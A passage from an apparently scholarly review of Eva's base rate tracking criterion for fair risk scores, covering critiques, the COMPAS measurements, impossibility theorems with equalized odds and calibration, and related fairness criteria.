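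Eva could answer that giving every house a 10 expresses a decision to treat them all rather than a prediction, and his criterion is about predictions. This reply doesn't help with a case that Fleisher takes from David Gray Grant, in which a credit-scoring algorithm overestimates the risk of default for some black applicants. Their estimated risks are still so far below the bank's cut-off that they all get their loans. These scores are predictions and violate base rate tracking, but they make no difference to anyone's welfare.

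The disagreement is about whether predictions can be unfair if they don't affect anyone. Eva's paper is about what he calls intrinsic fairness, which predictions have or lack regardless of how they are used, so he can say that Grant's algorithm is unfair but harmless. Hedden likewise thought that any fairness requirements on risk scores apply whether or not anyone acts on them. Fleisher prefers to treat all the statistical criteria as evidence, so a violation of base rate tracking can be a reason to suspect bias, but background knowledge about the case can remove the suspicion. This approach works well enough for a regulator, but it means giving up Eva's claim that statistics alone can establish that predictions are unfair.

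### Hu's critique

Hu's main objection is based on the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a person's probability may differ depending on which group is used. In one of Hu's examples, Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of those who are white and 80% of those who are 20, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. Although the scores are calibrated for race and for age, we still don't know what probability a score of 8 implies for Emily.

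Hu thinks Eva runs into the same difficulty. Eva writes that it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as having a much lower average risk of default than black applicants unless their default rate really is much lower. But algorithms score individuals, and a racial group's default rate gives an individual's risk only if race is the right reference class for that person. Eva can avoid the problem by saying that his claim is about the groups as wholes. Hu replies that fairness to groups matters much less than fairness to the people in them.

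The driver example shows why. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver with good credit, although his group has 2 accidents for every 3 in hers. He does not benefit from the algorithm being too generous to old drivers with bad credit.

Hu also doubts that the drivers' algorithm is fair. Credit helps to predict accidents among old drivers but not among young ones, so young drivers with bad credit get double the score of other young drivers for no statistical reason. Readers may overlook this because Eva's table lists only age and credit, as if no other information were available. Real scoring tools use far more information, which would usually include something that predicts accidents among young drivers.

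Eva's own criterion supports this complaint. Across both age groups, drivers with good credit have 5 accidents per 160 and drivers with bad credit have 7, a difference of 1/80. Their scores differ by 1/20, four times as much. The algorithm therefore satisfies base rate tracking between age groups but violates it between credit groups, so the verdict depends on which groups are compared.

Eva can answer that his claim concerns fairness between socially significant groups, and that credit groups aren't among them. He argued similarly in his 2024 paper, submitted before Hu's critique appeared. There he claimed that when an algorithm swaps the scores of two applicants from the same group, the better-qualified applicant suffers an injustice but the group does not, because the algorithm treats some members too harshly and others too leniently. Other statistical tests can detect such errors if there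 are many of them.

Base rate tracking deals with the reference class problem, since you can compare two groups' averages without a view about Emily's own risk. Group averages also matter more than Hu allows. In the invented redlining case, black applicants as a whole face a gap six times as large as their default rates justify, and nobody could discover that from one applicant's score.

The restriction to significant groups is harder to defend. Stewart, who has written with Eva on the criterion, notes that lists of protected groups often leave out rural people, although serious bias against them would surely matter. Eva criticized a rival test of fairness between individuals because its users must first make moral judgments about which traits are relevant. Users of base rate tracking must similarly judge which groups are significant, and the criterion includes no rule for deciding.

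### Links with the work on belief

Base rate tracking has clear similarities to Eva's work on rational belief, although this is an inference from the papers, not his own account of why he took up fairness. Risk scores work much like credences, and he lets the expected values in his criterion stand for physical chances, long-run frequencies or the credences of an idealized observer. In 2024 he suggested measuring the distance between two risk scores with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which he had earlier studied as a way of revising credences.

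Eva again argues from toy cases. He had used a cube factory to attack a rule about ignorance, and here he uses drivers and postal codes to attack weak calibration. Hu's worry about such cases applies more strongly to the fairness examples than to the cube factory. The cube example leaves out almost all detail because it describes a person who knows very little, whereas real scoring tools hold a great deal of data on the people they score.

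Stewart observes that the choice between differences and ratios also has a counterpart in epistemology. Bayesians measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by comparing the hypothesis's probability before and after the evidence. Some take the difference between the two probabilities, and others take the logarithm of their ratio. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 on the difference measure, but counts far more on the ratio measure. Many arguments about confirmation depend on which measure one picks.

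The choice between the difference and ratio versions matters for fairness when the predicted event is rare. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.01 and 0.02 and average scores of 0.11 and 0.12. These scores satisfy base rate tracking, even though the second group is twice as risky and gets nearly the same average score. They badly fail the ratio version. To choose among distance measures for learning conditionals, Eva and his co-authors added a requirement about expected accuracy that only one measure met. He offered no such requirement for fairness, and in 2024 he still had no preference between the two versions.

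## Theorems and applications since 2023

Eva's 2022 paper relied on invented cases, but in 2023 he helped test the base rate tracking criterion on COMPAS, a real algorithm. In 2024 he published two more papers about the criterion, one on its compatibility with other fairness criteria and one defending it against a rival that compares individuals.

### Measuring COMPAS

Victor Crespo, Javier Rando, Eva, Vijay Keswani and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong presented *Reevaluating COMPAS* at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They compared each ethnic group's average COMPAS score with its actual reoffending rate and found a significant departure from base rate tracking on all four of their measures. COMPAS satisfies weak calibration and predictive parity, which requires people labelled high risk to reoffend at the same rate in every group. Crespo and his co-authors concluded that anyone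 who accepts base rate tracking still has good reason to worry about racial bias in the tool.

COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, which complicates any such measurement. They sort defendants into ten bands, and an analyst has to convert each band to a number between 0 and 1 before comparing averages with base rates. The obvious method, dividing by ten, assumes that 70% of the people in band 7 reoffend, but the actual rate may differ.

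Errors in the measured base rates can also affect base rate tracking. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error lowered the rates but left the patterns across racial groups much the same. If two groups' true rates are 0.40 and 0.32, and the error raises both by a quarter, to 0.50 and 0.40, the gap that the average scores have to match grows from 0.08 to 0.10. The ratio stays at 5 to 4, so the ratio version of the criterion would be unaffected.

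### The impossibility theorem

Eva next worked with Rush Stewart, Shanna Slank and Reuben Stern on how base rate tracking relates to calibration and equalized odds. They published their results in the journal *Analysis* in October 2024.

Their proof that calibrated scores satisfy base rate tracking is short. A group's base rate is the sum, over all scores, of the share of the group that received the score times the share of those people who have the property. If the scores are calibrated, the second share equals the score, so the sum is also the group's average score. The average score minus the base rate is therefore zero in every group.

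This is awkward for the COMPAS result, because to the extent that COMPAS is weakly calibrated, its violation of base rate tracking comes from the numbers attached to its bands. Suppose weak calibration holds exactly, and 40% of the defendants in band 6 reoffend, whatever their race. An analyst could replace the 6 with 0.4 and convert the other bands in the same way. The new scores would be calibrated and so would satisfy base rate tracking, although COMPAS would still sort defendants into the same ten bands. The violation could still do harm, since a judge who reads 8 out of 10 as an 80% chance may misjudge how much two groups differ. A conversion table would fix the violation but would not address ProPublica's complaint, because the same people would be labelled high risk.

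The main theorem is that base rate tracking conflicts with equalized odds. Let S be a group's average score and R its base rate, as before. Let F be the average score of the people in the group who lack the property, and M the average amount by which the scores of those who have it fall short of 1. A share 1 − R of the group lacks the property and a share R has it, so

S = (1 − R)F + R(1 − M)

Subtracting R from both sides gives

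S − R = F − R(F + M)

Base rate tracking requires S − R to be the same in both groups, and equalized odds requires F and M to be the same. If both hold, R(F + M) must also be the same in both groups. So either the groups have equal base rates or F + M is zero, which means that everyone with the property scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

Stewart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the criteria by adding 1/6 to every score in their calibrated example, where the base rates are 2/3 in group A and 1/3 in group B.

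| Scores | Group | Everyone's score | S − R | F | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | A | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Calibrated | B | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Raised by 1/6 | A | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Raised by 1/6 | B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both sets satisfy base rate tracking and violate equalized odds, but only the first is calibrated.

By the same algebra, the gap between two groups' average scores under equalized odds is 1 − F − M times the gap between their base rates. If F and M are both 0.3, base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 give average scores of 0.54 and 0.42, so a gap of 0.30 in base rates becomes a gap of only 0.12 in average scores. An imperfect algorithm that meets equalized odds therefore misstates how much the groups differ, usually by understating the difference.

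The conflict that Kleinberg and his co-authors found remains when calibration is replaced with base rate tracking, which does not require accuracy. The conflict therefore does not depend on calibration's accuracy requirement, which may not be a matter of fairness at all.

Stewart and colleagues concluded only that the two criteria can't both be necessary for fairness, so Eva can give up equalized odds and cite Hedden's coin example, which violates it but satisfies base rate tracking. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) are not convinced by this example. Hedden's algorithm has each coin's exact chance of landing heads as input, whereas no real tool has a defendant's exact chance of reoffending, if such a chance exists. They suspect that this difference puts the coin example outside the kind of case equalized odds is meant for.

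As a compromise, Reich and Vijaykumar proposed in 2020 that scores should be calibrated, while equal error rates should apply only to the yes-or-no decisions based on those scores. Stewart and colleagues note that the same split between scores and decisions would work for base rate tracking.

### A mistake about ratios

Eva had left open whether to compare differences or ratios, so the ratio version might have offered another way to avoid the conflict with equalized odds. Stewart and colleagues claimed that it conflicts with equalized odds under exactly the same conditions as the difference version. They omitted the proof from their February 2024 preprint on the grounds that it is similar to the first one.

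The claim is false as stated. Suppose two groups have base rates of 1/3 and 2/3, and in both groups everyone with the property scores 1/2 and everyone without it scores 0. The average scores are 1/6 and 1/3, half of each group's base rate, so the ratio version holds. F is 0 and M is 1/2 in both groups, so equalized odds holds too. Yet the base rates differ and the scores aren't perfect.

Dividing the formula for S by R shows what went wrong:

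S/R = F/R + 1 − F − M

If F and M are the same in both groups, the ratio version requires F/R to be the same too. It follows only that either the groups have equal base rates or F is 0, meaning that everyone without the property scores 0.

The scores in the counterexample already separate the two kinds of people perfectly, so doubling them would make them perfect predictions. But F can also be 0 when an algorithm misses people. For example, a fraud detector could give a score of 1 when it finds conclusive proof and 0 otherwise, and catch half of the fraudsters in every group. It would satisfy both criteria, and doubling its scores would not help it find the rest. Such a tool is conceivable for fraud but not for reoffending, where it would have to give a score of exactly 0 to every defendant who will not reoffend. The impossibility therefore still holds in the cases that started the debate.

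Nielsen and Stewart repeated the mistaken claim in September 2024. Stewart repeated it in November, in a paper that also contains a theorem about scores just like those in the counterexample.

### Fairness to every group at once

That theorem is part of Stewart's attempt to choose between the two versions. He asks what scores would look like if they satisfied a criterion for every possible group, including groups of one person, and calls this the criterion's ideal. No real algorithm will reach it, but he thinks it shows the conception of fairness behind the criterion.

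If base rate tracking must hold between all groups, including groups of one person, it requires perfect prediction whenever some people have the property and others lack it. The base rates for a person who has the property and a person who doesn't are 1 and 0, so the first person's score must be exactly 1 higher than the second's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only such scores are 1 and 0. Stewart's results for the other criteria are weaker.

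| Criterion | Scores that satisfy it for every possible group |
|---|---|
| Calibration, base rate tracking | 1 for everyone with the property and 0 for everyone without it |
| Ratio base rate tracking | The same score for everyone with the property and 0 for everyone without it |
| Equalized odds | The same score for everyone with the property, and the same score for everyone without it |
| Weak calibration | No score shared by a person with the property and a person without it |

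Under weak calibration, an algorithm could give every reoffender a score of 0 and everyone else a score of 1 and still count as ideally fair. The ratio version allows an algorithm to give everyone 0. If the scores were for success at university and a college admitted only people with high scores, this would be unfair to a well-qualified student.

Stewart considers three uses for these ideals. He rejects the most ambitious, on which a criterion can be necessary for fairness only if its ideal is attractive. Anything that follows from a necessary condition is also necessary, and some of these consequences will be too weak to have an attractive ideal. He is more sympathetic to using ideals to test whether a whole set of criteria is sufficient for fairness. He thinks they can at least help break ties, and on that basis he leans towards the difference version.

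This is a modest advantage. Perfect scores satisfy both versions, so a regulator can't use the ideals to decide which kind of imperfection is worse. The difference version's weakness with rare events seems more pressing than the ratio version's treatment of groups of one.

Stewart also proved a version of his result that allows for error. If base rate tracking holds to within 0.1 for every possible pair of groups, then every individual's score is within 0.1 of the truth. So an algorithm that gives even one reoffender a score of 0.8 will fail by more than 0.1 for some pair of groups. Eva therefore has a good reason to restrict the criterion to significant groups, since otherwise every useful tool would fail badly.

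### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart took a different approach to the impossibility theorems, assuming that equalized odds is necessary for fairness and looking for a part of calibration compatible with it. They chose a condition they call Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. Calibrated scores always meet this condition because their average within each group is that group's base rate.

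An example shows that the two conditions are compatible. Two groups of three people have base rates of 1/3 and 2/3, and everyone with the property receives a score of 2/3 while everyone without it receives 1/3. Equalized odds holds, and each base rate lies within the range of scores. The average scores are 4/9 and 5/9, so base rate tracking fails.

Spanning and base rate tracking yield opposite results in Eva's own examples. In the driver case, both age groups have a base rate of 3/80, but the lowest score anyone gets is 1/20, or 4/80, so the algorithm violates Spanning even though Eva considered it fair to both groups. In the redlining case, with the numbers given earlier, the base rates of 0.49 and 0.41 lie between the scores of 0.2 and 0.8, so the bank's scores satisfy Spanning. Anyone who shares Eva's view of redlining therefore needs a stronger criterion than Spanning. His verdict on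 the drivers is less secure, because the scores overstate the risk of both age groups. Nielsen and Stewart think such overconfidence can be unfair to a group regardless of what happens to other groups, though they allow that Spanning may be a requirement of accuracy rather than fairness.

They also discuss the worry that Spanning is too easy to satisfy, since a company could give one person in each group a 0 and another a 1. They reply that assigning scores haphazardly may violate equalized odds, and that nobody can be sure of satisfying both conditions this way without already knowing who has the property.

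This is true only if equalized odds has to hold exactly. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. A company gives everyone a score of 0.5, except for one random person in each group who gets 0 and another who gets 1. Spanning holds, and the average scores compared under equalized odds differ by less than 0.001, although the scores contain no information about anyone. These scores violate base rate tracking, because the average scores are equal and the base rates are not. Nielsen and Stewart never proposed their two conditions as sufficient for fairness, and in practice the two together permit many different ways of scoring people.

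### Fairness between individuals

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that fairness means treating similar individuals similarly. Their Lipschitz condition requires any two people's risk scores to differ by no more than the people themselves do, on a scale that measures differences relevant to the task. Eva argued in his 2024 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that nobody knows how to construct this scale.

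His example is an algorithm that predicts whether people will like the next James Bond film. To apply the Lipschitz condition, someone must decide which traits make two people relevantly similar and how much each trait counts. Dwork and colleagues suggested that machine learning could help by finding the traits that best predict the outcome. But that means using a second algorithm to assess whether the first is fair. If the second must also satisfy the condition, it needs its own similarity scale, and so on without end. Usually, several models that rely on different traits are also equally accurate, and each would produce a different scale.

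Dwork and colleagues also suggested letting people have a say in how they are compared with others. Eva replied that a member of a minority who was too optimistic about race relations might choose a scale that ignores racial bias, and the algorithm would then count as fair. Dwork's group also suggested using human judgment, but Fleisher had pointed out that human judges have biases too, often without knowing it.

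Eva thinks groups avoid the problem because their similarity can be measured by base rates, without choosing or weighing traits. For the Bond algorithm, two groups are similar to the extent that similar proportions of them like the film.

One could object that individuals have something like base rates too, since each person either has the property or lacks it. If we count two people as identical when they have the same outcome and as completely different otherwise, the Lipschitz condition requires everyone with the same outcome to get the same score, which is Stewart's ideal for equalized odds. This scale is precise, but hardly any real algorithm could meet the resulting condition. An algorithm can satisfy base rate tracking between large groups while making many mistakes about individuals, so Eva is right that groups are easier to work with.

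Eva split base rate tracking into two conditions, that the gap in average scores be no larger than the gap in base rates and that it be no smaller. These are group counterparts of the Lipschitz condition and its reverse. He called the split trivial, but the two conditions together are weaker than base rate tracking because they compare only the sizes of the gaps. Suppose group A has a base rate of 0.2 and an average score of 0.4, while group B has a base rate of 0.4 and an average score of 0.2. Both gaps are 0.2, so the scores meet both conditions, even though the algorithm rates the safer group as twice as risky. Base rate tracking rules this out because A's average score minus B's is 0.2, while A's base rate minus B's is −0.2. Requiring the group with the higher base rate to have the higher average score fixes the problem.

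Swapped scores, which base rate tracking misses, pose a more serious challenge. In a case that Dwork and colleagues called a self-fulfilling prophecy, a lender gives good scores to the least qualified members of a group so that their defaults will damage the group's record. If the lender takes those scores from well-qualified members, the Lipschitz condition could detect the swap, as long as some similar applicants kept their proper scores.

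Eva replied that this advantage of the Lipschitz condition means little as long as nobody can say who is similar to whom. He also made a more practical reply, that other group tests would detect a large number of swaps, and a simple case supports it. Suppose 50 members of a group will default and score 0.9, and 50 will repay and score 0.1. If the lender swaps the scores of 20 defaulters with those of 20 repayers, the group's average stays at 0.5, but the average score of those who will repay rises from 0.1 to 0.42.

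Eva admits that it is hard to decide which tests to add to base rate tracking. He mentions calibration and equal rates of false positives and false negatives, among others. Calibration already implies base rate tracking, so adding it would make base rate tracking redundant. His own theorem rules out equal error rates of both kinds when they are measured by average scores, as in equalized odds. Weak calibration and equal error rates for yes-or-no decisions are still available.

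### Work from 2025 and 2026

As of August 2026, Duke University's list of Eva's journal articles contains nothing later than the impossibility theorem. Other researchers have continued to work on questions he set aside.

Eva treats the quality of the data separately from the fairness of the predictions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports racial bias of between 12% and 19% in the COMPAS dataset, depending on which of three causal methods is used. If the recorded base rates exaggerate how often black defendants reoffend, scores that match them will satisfy the base rate tracking criterion and repeat the exaggeration. A court would therefore need to check its records before relying on the criterion.

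Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that the only formal test of a predictive procedure's fairness is equal predictive values across demographic groups, meaning that a given label is equally reliable whoever receives it. Eva's redlining bank would pass this test if it labeled everyone from Northside high risk, because half of those people default, whether they are black or white.

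Hinsch addresses objections to such a bank with a separate test, which requires the burdens on individuals to be proportionate and the results to fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society. The bank could keep its scores but would have to justify how it uses them, whereas on Eva's account the scores themselves are unfair to black applicants.
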